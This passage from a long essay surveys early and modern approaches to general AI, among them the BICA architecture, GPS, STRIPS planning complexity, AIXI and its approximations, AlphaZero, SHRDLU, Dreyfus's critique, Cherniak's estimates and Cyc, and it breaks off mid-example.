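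The architecture has eight components. Four are memories: working, semantic (for general knowledge), episodic (for experiences) and procedural. The others are an input-output buffer, a "cognitive map" that indexes the memories, a system of reward and punishment, and a "driving engine" that operates the rest. Several of these also appear in the Common Model.

The most precisely specified part of the architecture is the schema, the format in which it stores knowledge. A schema is a graph whose nodes generally refer to other schemas. Every node has the same set of about 20 attributes, most of which usually keep their default values. To use a schema, the driving engine copies it into working memory, binds the copy to other items, checks whether its conditions hold and may then execute it. An early version of the program used a schema for the face of a cube to recognise such faces in a line drawing.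 It reproduced the Necker cube effect, in which a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations.

The team were much less definite about how an agent would arrive at the right schemas. Their longest example is a conversation in a virtual city. A character called Boss gets out of the agent's car, tells the agent to go home and fill the tank, and mentions that he will take a train. The agent offers him a lift to the station. The team explained this using "mental states" with labels such as I-Now, Boss-Goal and I-Imagined. Some of the steps are nearly ready to program. The agent associates filling the tank with a petrol pump, and the pump with a petrol station. It has seen only one petrol station in the city, so it knows where to go.

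Other steps have little more than a name. When Boss speaks, the team wrote, "the architecture understands that there is a new agent in the current scene". This is almost exactly McDermott's example, because if "understands" becomes "performs G0034", the reader cannot tell how a sentence turns into the contents of Boss-Goal. The team's plan for the next phase placed the perception and production of language outside their eight components. The printed report also gives no rule that would lead the agent to think of a lift rather than an umbrella. The team presented the conversation as an illustration, and began by asking what implementing it would take.

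Their account of learning has a similar gap. The team listed instructions that would teach a robot the meaning of "to the right of the pillar": face the pillar, memorise the distance, turn right until the pillar is no longer straight ahead, and so on. They assumed that each instruction would activate a schema the robot already associated with those words. The final instructions, to do the same with any object instead of the pillar and to store the result, are left to a "meta-schema". The report gives no procedure for how the meta-schema would generalise from one example, which is the hard part.

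The team did build a prototype of the core components. They also used a program to arrange words on a cognitive map, based on dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms. The words varied most along an axis from good to bad. The second axis ran from calming to exciting, and the third concerned dominance. The results were consistent in three languages.

| Part | Specified | Built | Mostly a name |
|---|---|---|---|
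| Schemas | Nodes, attributes and steps for using a schema | Creating, matching and binding schemas | Generalising from instructions |
| Mental states | Labels, and how I-Next becomes I-Now | I-Now, I-Next and I-Past | Working out what another person wants |
| Cognitive map | A space in which distance reflects meaning | Prototype maps, and the map of words | Guiding the agent towards new concepts |
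| Reward and punishment | Its role as the source of the agent's values | Absent from the list of prototypes | The rule for learning values |

The table may understate the team's work, because their detailed design, code documentation and demonstrations were on a CD that accompanied the report. But the printed report has no test scores for the architecture, although the team proposed some good tests. In one, a player tries to leave a maze ahead of a guard who stands behind a glass wall. In some rounds, without warning, a mirror image of the player replaces the guard. The image copies every move, so the player can't trick it, but it doesn't block the exit. Most of the undergraduates who tried the game succeeded within 10 to 20 rounds. For the architecture, the team reported only that they had analysed difficult cases "to make sure that we can handle them".

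The team deferred other work as well. On George Mason University's *BICA Project* page, they had proposed matching the components to brain structures in a way that would "in principle" allow later elaboration down to single neurons. This was only a plan, and the team labelled their chapter on the next phase a vision. But they described the specification in the present tense as capable of human-like cognition. At most, a program that followed the specification might have that capability, and the only such program was the prototype.

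### Why the second phase never started

DARPA never funded the second phase. Kevin Coughlin of New Jersey's *Star-Ledger* reported this in March 2007 after the programme's manager, David Gunning, confirmed it by email. Participants had heard rumours since late 2006 but nothing official, and DARPA's website was still inviting proposals. In August, Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) still described BICA as if it were continuing.

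The agency gave no specific reason. Its spokeswoman, Jan Walker, cited "changing priorities" and told Coughlin that DARPA reviewed its programmes every 18 months based on resources and technical progress. A common explanation is that DARPA found the second phase too ambitious, but *DARPA Ends Brain Reverse Engineering Project* (2007), a blog post from the day after Coughlin's article, called this speculation. Others suspected that the agency was turning from basic research to faster projects for troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, but Kei Koizumi, an analyst at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, had seen no convincing data for such a shift. DARPA continued to work on the wider subject. It was cutting only 300,000 dollars from its cognitive programmes for 2008 and was still developing a software assistant that learned its users' habits.

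Nobody built BICA's machines, but the programme's cancellation is not evidence that the designs would have failed. Randall O'Reilly of the University of Colorado, a participant who had compared the programme to the Apollo project, conceded that progress would have been hard to measure. NASA could tell whether it had landed people on the Moon, whereas one idea for BICA was to train the software on a video game and then grade it on a new one.

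### The case for provisional names

McDermott's standard would be too strict if it prevented researchers from naming anything they could not yet specify, because the research is often meant to find the specification. Agre reported that people in AI defended their work in roughly these terms. They expected any mechanism to prove inadequate eventually, but thought that building it exposed problems and improved their ideas for the next one. Agre had some sympathy with this defense, because he thought the early programs were far more sophisticated than previous mechanical theories of mind, and that the objection that they weren't "really" reasoning could miss the point. McDermott himself wrote that exploring weird ideas was the only way to make progress.

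A name also records what a component is for. A programmer who finds only the label G0034 in the code cannot tell whether the component is failing. The name becomes a problem when no result could persuade anyone to withdraw it. That is why the mirror game and O'Reilly's second video game mattered more to BICA than another diagram would have.

The George Mason architecture includes a cognitive map, a term that was useful long before anyone had a mechanism for it. When Tolman proposed that rats form cognitive maps, he did not know how a brain might store one. He could still test the idea, because a rat with a map of a maze should cope with a blocked path better than a rat that has only memorised a series of turns. In 1978, John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel's *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* connected the idea to the hippocampus, and the George Mason University team traced their own component to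 that book. By the time the team used the term, its meaning had stretched in the way Agre described. Their map is an abstract space of meanings in which one direction runs from bad to good. Evidence that rats have maps of mazes doesn't show that such a space could guide a machine towards new ideas.

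## General methods whose computing cost grows too fast

Some designs for general intelligence use methods that apply to almost any problem and are exact enough to program, or at least to write as a formula. But the computing they need can grow so quickly with the size of the problem that a method could solve one puzzle in seconds but never finish another a few times larger.

### The General Problem Solver

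Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon introduced the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1959. They wanted a single method for every kind of problem, with knowledge about each subject added separately. The user describes a start state, a goal state and a set of operators, which are actions that change one state into another. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the program also needs a procedure for identifying differences between states and a table linking each difference to the operators that might reduce it.

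GPS uses means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks up an operator that might reduce it. If the operator's conditions hold, GPS applies it and compares again. If they don't, GPS makes meeting them a subgoal and works on it the same way. If a subgoal fails, GPS goes back and tries another operator.

In one of GPS's puzzles, a monkey wants some bananas that hang out of reach, and a box is elsewhere in the room. The first difference from the goal is that the monkey's hand is empty. The table matches this difference with grabbing the bananas, but the monkey would have to be standing on the box underneath them, so getting the box there becomes a subgoal. To push the box, the monkey must first get next to it, which is another subgoal that it can achieve by walking. GPS can then work back through the subgoals and have the monkey walk to the box,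 push it under the bananas, climb up and grab them.

In *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, Ernst and Newell (1967) described trying to make GPS more general by applying it to eleven tasks: the monkey, the Tower of Hanoi, missionaries and cannibals, a father and sons crossing a river, water jugs, a three-coin puzzle, simple integration, logic theorems, sentence parsing, letter series, and the bridges of Königsberg. GPS solved problems of every kind except the last, which has no solution. One program could therefore handle very different subjects, but the problems were simple, and a format flexible enough to express all of them made it harder for GPS's procedures to find useful differences.

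People also had to do much of the work for each task. They chose how to describe a state, wrote the operators and their conditions, defined the differences and ranked them by difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. If the differences are the disks' positions and the largest disk is ranked hardest to move, means-ends analysis leads directly to the solution. GPS first tries to move the largest disk, finds smaller ones in the way, and makes clearing them a subgoal. With the ranking reversed, it would place the smallest disk first and then have to move it again. Ranking the differences correctly therefore provided much of the solution, and GPS carried nothing over from one task to help it rank the differences in the next.

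### The cost of a longer problem

If a problem has ten choices at every step and its solution takes twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible paths. A computer that checks a billion paths a second would need about 3,200 years to try them all.

A good subgoal can greatly shorten the search. If a state ten steps into the solution is known, the program can search for each half separately. Each half has 10¹⁰ paths, which take ten seconds, so the whole search takes about 20 seconds. Correct subgoals at steps five, ten and fifteen would cut this to less than a thousandth of a second.

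But the midpoint has to be correct. If the program has a million candidates and no way to tell them apart, testing each for 20 seconds takes up to 231 days. In the worst case, every ten-step path leads to a different state, which gives 10¹⁰ candidates. Testing them all would take more than 6,000 years, longer than the original search. Subgoals save time when the program knows which one to set, and GPS got that knowledge largely from the people who wrote the differences and the table.

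Small demonstrations make this growth easy to miss. With the same ten choices at each step, an exhaustive search takes a ten-thousandth of a second for a five-step problem, ten seconds for ten steps and more than eleven days for fifteen. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three more steps in the same time, which someone who had seen only the two shorter problems might not expect. Missionaries and cannibals, the puzzle about ferrying three of each across a river, has at most 32 arrangements of people and boat, and the Tower of Hanoi with four disks has 81. A program could simply list all of these, so solving such puzzles is weak evidence that a method can solve a large problem. The rapid growth in search time, known as combinatorial explosion, was a central complaint of the Lighthill report, a 1973 review of British AI research.

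The calculation overestimates the search required because many paths lead to the same state. A program that records the states it has visited doesn't have to explore them twice. It can also search forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet, without being given the midpoint. That would reduce the twenty-step problem to roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ paths, although the program would have to store billions of states and would need an exact description of the goal state. With a forty-step solution, the number of paths would return to about 10²⁰ even with this method.

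### What planners can and cannot guarantee

GPS led to a long line of planning programs. The most influential was STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971. It described each action by listing the conditions that must hold beforehand, the facts the action makes true and the facts it makes false. All other facts stay the same. For instance, block A can be put on block B only if the tops of both are clear. Afterwards A is on B, and the top of B is no longer clear.

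Even with actions this simple, subgoals interfere with each other. In a famous example, block C sits on block A, and B stands next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the planner starts by putting B on C, it can't reach A, which is now under both of them. If it starts by moving C aside and putting A on B, it can't move B without taking A off again. Each subgoal is easy, but a planner that finishes one before it plans for the other fails. HACKER, a planner from 1973, could solve the problem only with what its author, Gerald Sussman, called a "hack".

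Earl Sacerdoti's 1975 planner, NOAH, left the order of steps open until there was a reason to choose one. David Chapman set out to copy it for use in a larger system. He writes in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1985) that after four readings of Sacerdoti's work and three misconceived attempts, he had "a planner that worked, but no idea why". He replaced it with TWEAK, a simpler planner that he could analyse mathematically, and published the results in a journal article in 1987.

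Chapman proved that TWEAK's plans are always correct and that it will find a plan if one exists. He also proved that planning in TWEAK's format is undecidable. Any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can be rewritten as a planning problem that has a solution only if the machine halts. No program can determine in every case whether a Turing machine will halt, so no planner can always determine whether a plan exists. TWEAK may therefore search forever when there is no plan to find.

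Chapman warned that this theorem is weaker than it looks. His proof used an infinite list of initial facts to represent the machine's endless tape. It also showed that the shortest plan can be arbitrarily long, not that a short plan is hard to find. He left open what happens when the list is finite. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, settled his question and showed how the answer depends on the kinds of operators allowed. If there are only finitely many possible facts, there are finitely many states, so a program can in principle examine all of them.

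The more practical problem was that TWEAK's actions were too simple to have indirect or uncertain effects, which Chapman thought ruled out most real domains. But planners of this type were efficient only because of that restriction. TWEAK could check in a reasonable time whether a fact would hold at some point in an unfinished plan, and Chapman's theorems suggested that richer actions would, in general, make such reasoning exponentially harder.

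Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied an even simpler format, in which every fact is a plain statement that is either true or false. Whether a plan exists is then decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most researchers expect that none can be solved in polynomial time. With 100 facts there can be 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰. Some plans are also too long to write down. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which for 64 disks is more than 10¹⁹.

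Bylander also found restrictions that make planning easy, but they have to be severe. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two conditions and two effects. More than thirty years later, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) were still working on the case with one condition and one effect, in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*.

### AIXI, an exact definition of an ideal agent

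GPS and STRIPS both need somebody to describe the problem. Marcus Hutter instead asked what the best possible agent would do if it knew nothing about its surroundings and had unlimited computing power. Such power would make perfect chess trivial, because a program could examine every possible game. But *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) points out that it would not by itself produce a program that drives a car, because nobody has defined that problem precisely. Hutter offered his ideal agent, AIXI, as a mathematical definition of the whole problem of AI.

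The agent acts in cycles. In each one it takes an action a and receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. AIXI chooses its action at time t by this formula, split here into two lines:

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] · w

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ

In the second line, each q is a program that might be running the agent's world. U is a universal Turing machine, in effect a programming language, which runs q on the agent's actions and prints the resulting observations and rewards. A program counts only if it reproduces everything the agent has experienced so far, along with the future under consideration. Its weight halves with every extra bit of its length, ℓ(q), so AIXI gives more weight to simple explanations without ruling out complicated ones.

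The first line is the rule for choosing an action. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until m steps ahead. Each Σ adds up the possible observations and rewards, weighted by w, and each "max" assumes that the agent will choose its best action once it has seen them. The "argmax" at the front picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose that only two programs fit the agent's experience, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the shorter one is four times as likely, with a probability of 80 per cent. In the shorter program's world, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing. In the other world, left earns nothing and right earns 5. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 1.0 for right, so AIXI goes right, although it gives left an 80 per cent chance of being better.

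The terms in AIXI's formula leave little to interpret, unlike the boxes in most design diagrams. Learning is the weighting of programs, and planning is the alternation of sums and maximums. The formula also covers curiosity, since AIXI will take an action just to gather information if that raises its expected reward within its horizon. The formula defines the goal exactly but gives no practical method for reaching it, a problem that chess also had for many years.

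### Why nobody can run it

No computer can calculate AIXI's choices exactly. The calculation would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the output in question. Because of the halting problem, which also affected Chapman's planners, no general procedure can tell these programs from ones that are merely slow.

Some quantities that a computer can't calculate exactly are still limit computable, meaning that a program can keep improving its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has done so. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argued that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable if it is to guide practical research, and proved that AIXI in its usual form isn't. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and a program that keeps refining its estimates may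 never find out that they are tied. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action within a small margin of the best, and Leike and Hutter showed that a version of AIXI that does this is limit computable.

Hutter had already designed a version, AIXItl, that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to l bits long that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will receive. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. In each cycle, it then runs all the remaining programs and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate.

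AIXItl's time per cycle is proportional to 2ˡ · t. Programs of 100 bits, enough for about twelve characters of ordinary text, give about 10³⁰ candidates. At a billion candidates a second, a single decision would take about 40 trillion years. The search for proofs adds to this time, and Hutter expected it to take even longer because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. AIXItl could also miss a good program if there is no short proof that the program never overestimates its expected reward.

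Hutter wrote that he had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions" and conceded that the problem seemed to have moved to a different level. In one of his examples, AIXI needs hardly any experience to read a message encrypted with RSA, because a very short program can recover the message by finding the two prime factors of a large number. But that program would take impossibly long to run. AIXI learns from as little data as possible but ignores computing time, while a real machine has to limit both.

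### A version that plays small games

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced both halves of the AIXI formula and built a version that runs on an ordinary workstation.

For planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures instead of working through all of them, and spends more simulations on actions that have done well so far. In the largest game they tried, a version of Pac-Man, the agent has 4 actions and up to 65,536 possible observations at each step. Looking four steps ahead could involve more than 10²¹ combinations of actions and observations, even without counting the rewards, but their program managed with 500 simulations per move.

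For learning, they replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models called prediction suffix trees. Each tree predicts the next bit of experience from the most recent bits, up to 96 in these experiments. A technique called context tree weighting efficiently averages over an enormous number of these trees, giving simpler trees more weight, as AIXI does with programs.

The agent learned eight small games from experience alone, without being told the rules, and came close to the best possible score on all of them. It matched or beat two rival learning programs throughout. The amount of experience and computing it needed varied a great deal:

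| Game | Experience before near-optimal play | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|
| A corridor of four cells, one of which gives a reward | 5,000 cycles | 0.1 seconds |
| Avoiding a tiger behind one of two doors, with an extra step of standing up | 50,000 cycles | 12.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 cycles | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with a deck of three cards | 5,000,000 cycles | 0.1 seconds |

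Most of these games needed little planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that only averages random simulations for each possible first action, the scores hardly changed except in the longer tiger game, where the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

Pac-Man was a harder test, with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states. The agent had only short-range information about walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, and it kept improving with more experience and search. But it had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

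This result matters because one program learned all of these games without being given the table of differences that GPS needed. But the approximation is far less general than the formula. AIXI considers every computable world, whereas this agent does badly in any world that a fairly small suffix tree can't predict. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. They also set its memory length, planning horizon and rate of random exploration separately for each game. AIXI seemed at first to have no such settings apart from its horizon.

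### The choice of programming language

Someone has to choose U, which acts as the programming language in AIXI's formula, although Hutter described AIXI as free of parameters. A program that is short in one language may be long in another, so this choice determines which worlds the agent initially considers likely. The choice matters little for pure prediction, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no such limit holds for an agent.

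Their most striking example is what they call a dogmatic prior. For any fixed behaviour that a computer could follow, however foolish, there is a language that gives a very high initial weight to a world that punishes deviation from it. This world looks normal as long as the agent keeps to that behaviour, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. An agent that never deviates cannot tell this world from a normal one, so it never sees any evidence against the threat.

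With rewards between 0 and 1, the initial weights can be set so that an obedient agent always gives the threat a probability of 91 per cent. Disobedience then has an expected value of at most 0.09, so the agent will obey as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obedience. More experience doesn't help, because the agent could test the threat only by disobeying. Leike's later thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), added a prior that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

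Nobody would choose such a language on purpose, and Leike and Hutter acknowledged that one of their constructions was unnatural. But they could not exclude unnatural languages, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They also proved that every possible policy is "Pareto optimal" across all computable worlds, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in some. Hutter had used this property as an argument for AIXI, but it does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

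A partial remedy is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs recommend. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends this theory to several agents, points to Thompson sampling. In this method, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief in it, and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration is risky. Hutter mentioned a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out and then cannot learn from the mistake. He thought such a robot would need some built-in abilities to survive, which brings back part of the hand design that AIXI was supposed to make unnecessary.

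### Typical problems and learned guidance

Results like Bylander's concern the worst case. Under the usual assumptions, they rule out a fast method that works on every planning problem, but they do not show how hard it is to solve the problems people actually want solved. Many of those problems have a structure that a program can use.

The planner FF, which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001, calculates from the operators themselves the sort of guidance that people had to write for GPS. It estimates how far a state is from the goal by solving a simplified problem in which actions never make anything false. A block that moves, for example, is then in its old place and its new one at once. The simplified problem is easy to solve, and the length of its solution indicates which states are worth exploring first.

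Solvers for logical formulas have had even more impressive results. They look for a way to make a formula true. When they hit a dead end, they work out which combination of choices caused it and never try that combination again. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to settle a question about colouring the whole numbers up to 7,825 in two colours. There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ colourings, yet the computation took about two days on 800 processors. The worst cases remain, however, and standard solvers can get stuck on formulas stating that eleven pigeons fit into ten holes without sharing, or twelve into eleven, even though this is obviously impossible.

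AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned its guidance. It uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, like the AIXI approximation, and David Silver worked on both. Veness and colleagues had suggested that learning better simulated moves would help their agent to scale. In AlphaZero, a neural network looks at a position in chess, shogi or Go and gives two outputs: a probability P for each legal move, and an estimate of who will win. The search then repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

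Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the move in the simulations so far, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c sets the balance between the two terms. A move that the network rates highly gets a large bonus at first, which shrinks as the search tries the move more often. At a new position, the search uses the network's estimate of the winner instead of playing the game out to the end.

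AlphaZero trained by playing against itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its predicted result closer to the actual one. The improved network then made the next search better. In 2018, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost 6.

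If guidance narrows the ten choices in the earlier calculation to two, a twenty-step problem has about a million paths instead of 10²⁰, and a computer can check them in a thousandth of a second. The number of paths still grows exponentially, but it becomes unmanageable only on much longer problems. Part of the computation has also moved to training, for which DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate 44 million games of chess.

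AlphaZero had advantages that a general agent lacks. People gave it the exact rules, so it could simulate any move perfectly, and every game ended with a clear result. Its successor MuZero was not given the rules for its search and instead learned its own model of the game. AlphaProof, which DeepMind presented in 2024, applied AlphaZero's approach to mathematics, where a proof checker can test whether each step is valid. By 2026, general language models often wrote whole proofs or programs, which a checker or a set of tests then accepted or rejected. Checking a finished proof usually takes far less computing than finding one, so these systems can make many wrong attempts, provided the problem has a checker.

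Guidance that works well on typical cases can still fail badly on unusual ones. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program based on AlphaZero's method. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it easily. It had learned to set up a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. Such positions rarely come up in normal play, so KataGo's excellent results against everybody else had not revealed the weakness.

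## Knowledge that had to be written by hand

AlphaZero could learn how to guide its search because a game has exact rules and a clear result. Ordinary conversation has neither, and in the 1970s and 1980s most researchers who wanted a computer to follow a conversation wrote down the necessary knowledge themselves. This worked well for small subjects but was much harder to extend to everything that people take for granted, partly because there is so much of it and partly because some of it may not consist of facts and rules.

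### A program that discussed toy blocks

SHRDLU was an MIT program that held typed conversations in English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids, a box and a robot hand. Terry Winograd wrote the program, and his *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971) includes a long sample conversation. When the user asked for a big red block, SHRDLU first moved a green block off the top of it. There were three pyramids, so when the user said "grasp the pyramid", it replied that it didn't understand which one. It could also explain its actions. When the user asked a series of "why" questions about one pyramid, SHRDLU answered that it had been clearing a cube, that it had cleared the cube to build a stack, and that it had built the stack because the user asked it to.

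SHRDLU combined grammar with knowledge of the scene. Grammatically, "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid is already on a block and should go into the box, or that it should go onto a block that is inside the box. SHRDLU checked the scene, found that the first reading didn't fit, and carried out the second. It stored its knowledge of actions as short procedures. To pick something up, for example, it had to grasp the object and raise its hand, and either step could set further goals, such as clearing the object's top.

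The user could also add rules in English. In the sample dialogue, he says that he likes blocks that aren't red but doesn't like anything that supports a pyramid. SHRDLU turned this into two rules, one for proving that he liked an object by showing that it was a block and wasn't red, and another that made the proof fail if the object supported a pyramid. It could then work out that he didn't like the box, which had a pyramid in it.

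*What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) quotes a version of the same conversation in which the user talks about owning things instead of liking them. SHRDLU gives the corresponding answer, because only the label has changed. This is nearly Drew McDermott's renaming test, and it suggests that the program had no information to distinguish liking a box from owning it. Dreyfus also quotes Herbert Simon's similar point that SHRDLU could check only whether something had the tag "owned". A program that understood ownership might recall how it had acquired the box, look for a receipt, or respond differently to a request to move somebody else's box.

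### Why SHRDLU's rules did not extend further

SHRDLU could learn from one sentence that a "steeple" is a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and then build one. Winograd warned that this was a little deceptive, because the definition used only concepts the program already had. His counterexample was the "face" of a block, which is part of an object but not an object itself. SHRDLU had no category for such things, and adding one could affect the program wherever it dealt with parts and wholes.

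He distinguished between facts that anyone can add, such as the position of a block, and the basic categories into which a program divides its world. The categories depend on one another, so a programmer has to revise them together. A conversation about cooking or money would need new categories as well as new facts.

Understanding even a simple sentence can require knowledge from outside its subject. If someone put a heavy book on a table "and it broke", "it" probably means the table, but if he put down a butterfly's wing, "it" probably means the wing. SHRDLU could use facts about its scene to work out what a pronoun referred to, but it had no general knowledge of what breaks what. In another of Winograd's examples, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated revolution". The grammar is the same, but "they" means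 the councilmen in the first version and the women in the second.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, used the term "micro-worlds" for small artificial domains like the blocks table. They acknowledged in 1970 that almost any statement about a micro-world would be false of the real world, but they hoped to learn general principles from a collection of them. By 1973 they reported that attempts to extend SHRDLU had "not gone very far" because its implementation was so complex. Winograd himself later described the AI programs of that period as "much too literal". Dreyfus collected these remarks as evidence that the whole approach had stalled.

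### Dreyfus's objection to micro-worlds

Minsky and Papert explained why they expected the approach to work, using a fragment of a story in which a girl named Janet tells another child that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. To understand this, a program needs some knowledge of time, people, bargaining, ownership, toys, food and motives. The list grew quickly, but they thought it was "not endless" and "only large", and that after a while new concepts would become harder to find and less necessary.

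Dreyfus saw no reason to expect the list to converge. He argued that the worlds of business and the theatre each make sense only to somebody who already understands everyday life, so they are not self-contained pieces that add up to it. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted this with physics, where researchers can start from simple isolated systems because the same laws presumably apply everywhere. A program for blocks and a program for shops may share no laws from which to build an understanding of Janet's offer.

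Dreyfus also argued that much of common sense is a skill. A programmer might write the rule that a child who already has a toy won't want another as a present. In a 1998 lecture at the University of Houston, Dreyfus pointed out that rules like this fail for marbles and cookies, and that the exceptions have exceptions, since a child can have too many marbles. People deal with such cases without consulting a list. A child may learn how liquids behave by playing with them for years and remembering typical cases, without having a theory of liquids that a programmer could write down.

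Melanie Mitchell's list of fallacies includes one from Dreyfus, which is to treat a narrow success as a step towards general intelligence. He later called it the "first-step fallacy", a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Climbing a hill brings a person closer to the sky, but gives them no reason to think that more climbing will reach it. SHRDLU's success was weak evidence for general understanding because its method relied on a complete list of everything on the table.

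This criticism weakens an argument for optimism, but it doesn't show that the next step must fail. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert had already accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think none existed. Dreyfus conceded in 1992 that nobody had proved the symbolic approach impossible. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early ones, and guesses that he would have found it persuasive at the time. The disagreement was partly about how much knowledge a mind contains, so one way to test it was to estimate that amount and try to write the knowledge down.

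### Three million elements

In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak estimated how many items the mind would contain. He assumed, as many cognitive scientists did, that the mind is something like a very large program.

| Part of the mind | Items | How Cherniak estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Words and concepts | 100,000 | An abridged dictionary, and a second of similar size for concepts |
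| General knowledge | 100,000 | As many entries as the two dictionaries together |
| Goals | 100,000 | About as many as the facts |
| Personal memories | 2,000,000 | One memory a minute for 70 years, excluding sleep and the nine tenths that people forget |
| Things recognised by sight | 200,000 | Chinese characters, chess positions, faces and places |
| Other senses | 200,000 | The same as sight |
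| Movements | 200,000 | The same as sight |

Cherniak's total is about three million items, most of which depends on a guess about how much people forget. If they forget 99 per cent of their waking minutes instead of 90, the total falls to about 1.1 million. He claimed only that the figure might be right to within a factor of a hundred or so. As a check, he calculated whether the brain had room for ten million items. He assumed that a fifth of the cortex's 50 trillion synapses store them and that each synapse holds one bit, which leaves a million bits per item, or about 60 typed pages.

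Cherniak thought that researchers paid too little attention to how well methods work on so many items. His example was checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent. The textbook method is a truth table, which has one line for every combination of true and false, so three propositions need eight lines and n propositions need 2ⁿ. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks a line in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 3 × 10²³ lines a second. If it had run since the beginning of the universe, which he put at 20 billion years ago, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. It could not have finished a table for 138 independent propositions, which has more than 3 × 10⁴¹. Using today's estimate of 13.8 billion years reduces the largest table it could have finished by just one proposition.

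The calculation applies only to checking consistency with truth tables. Solvers like the one that settled the question about colouring whole numbers avoid most of the table. Despite the numbers, Cherniak concluded only that a mind has to use quick methods that are sometimes wrong, and people evidently do.

These shortcuts make the program harder to verify. Software of the time typically had about one error in every 100 statements, even after proper testing. At that rate, a mind's program with ten million elements of 100 statements each would contain around ten million errors. Formal proofs of correctness could not rule them out, because programmers had managed such proofs only for programs of a few hundred lines. The parts of a mind also depend on one another, so an error in one belief can spread to others, and nobody can test every combination.

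Testing a sample of situations is more practical. But the tester must know which situations matter and how often they occur, and Cherniak saw no exact way to specify this for the whole of human life. It is also unclear what counts as a bug in a method that is supposed to be wrong sometimes. He concluded that people might build a program for the mind and still be unable to show that it was the right one. He allowed that a program with a different and simpler structure might behave just as intelligently.

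### How Cyc stored common sense

In 1984, Douglas Lenat began the largest attempt to write down common sense, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He was already known for AM and Eurisko, programs that made discoveries by applying and modifying rules of thumb. Both worked well at first and then stopped producing new results, which Lenat attributed to how little knowledge they contained. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing around 1983 that nearly every branch of AI was "hitting the same brick wall" for lack of common sense.

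His new project, Cyc, was meant to contain what encyclopedia writers assume their readers already know. Lenat (1995) gave examples. People have to be awake to eat. They can't remember events that haven't happened yet. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

Cyc's staff wrote such facts in a formal language based on logic. In simplified notation, two of them might be:

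isa(IsaacNewton, Physicist)

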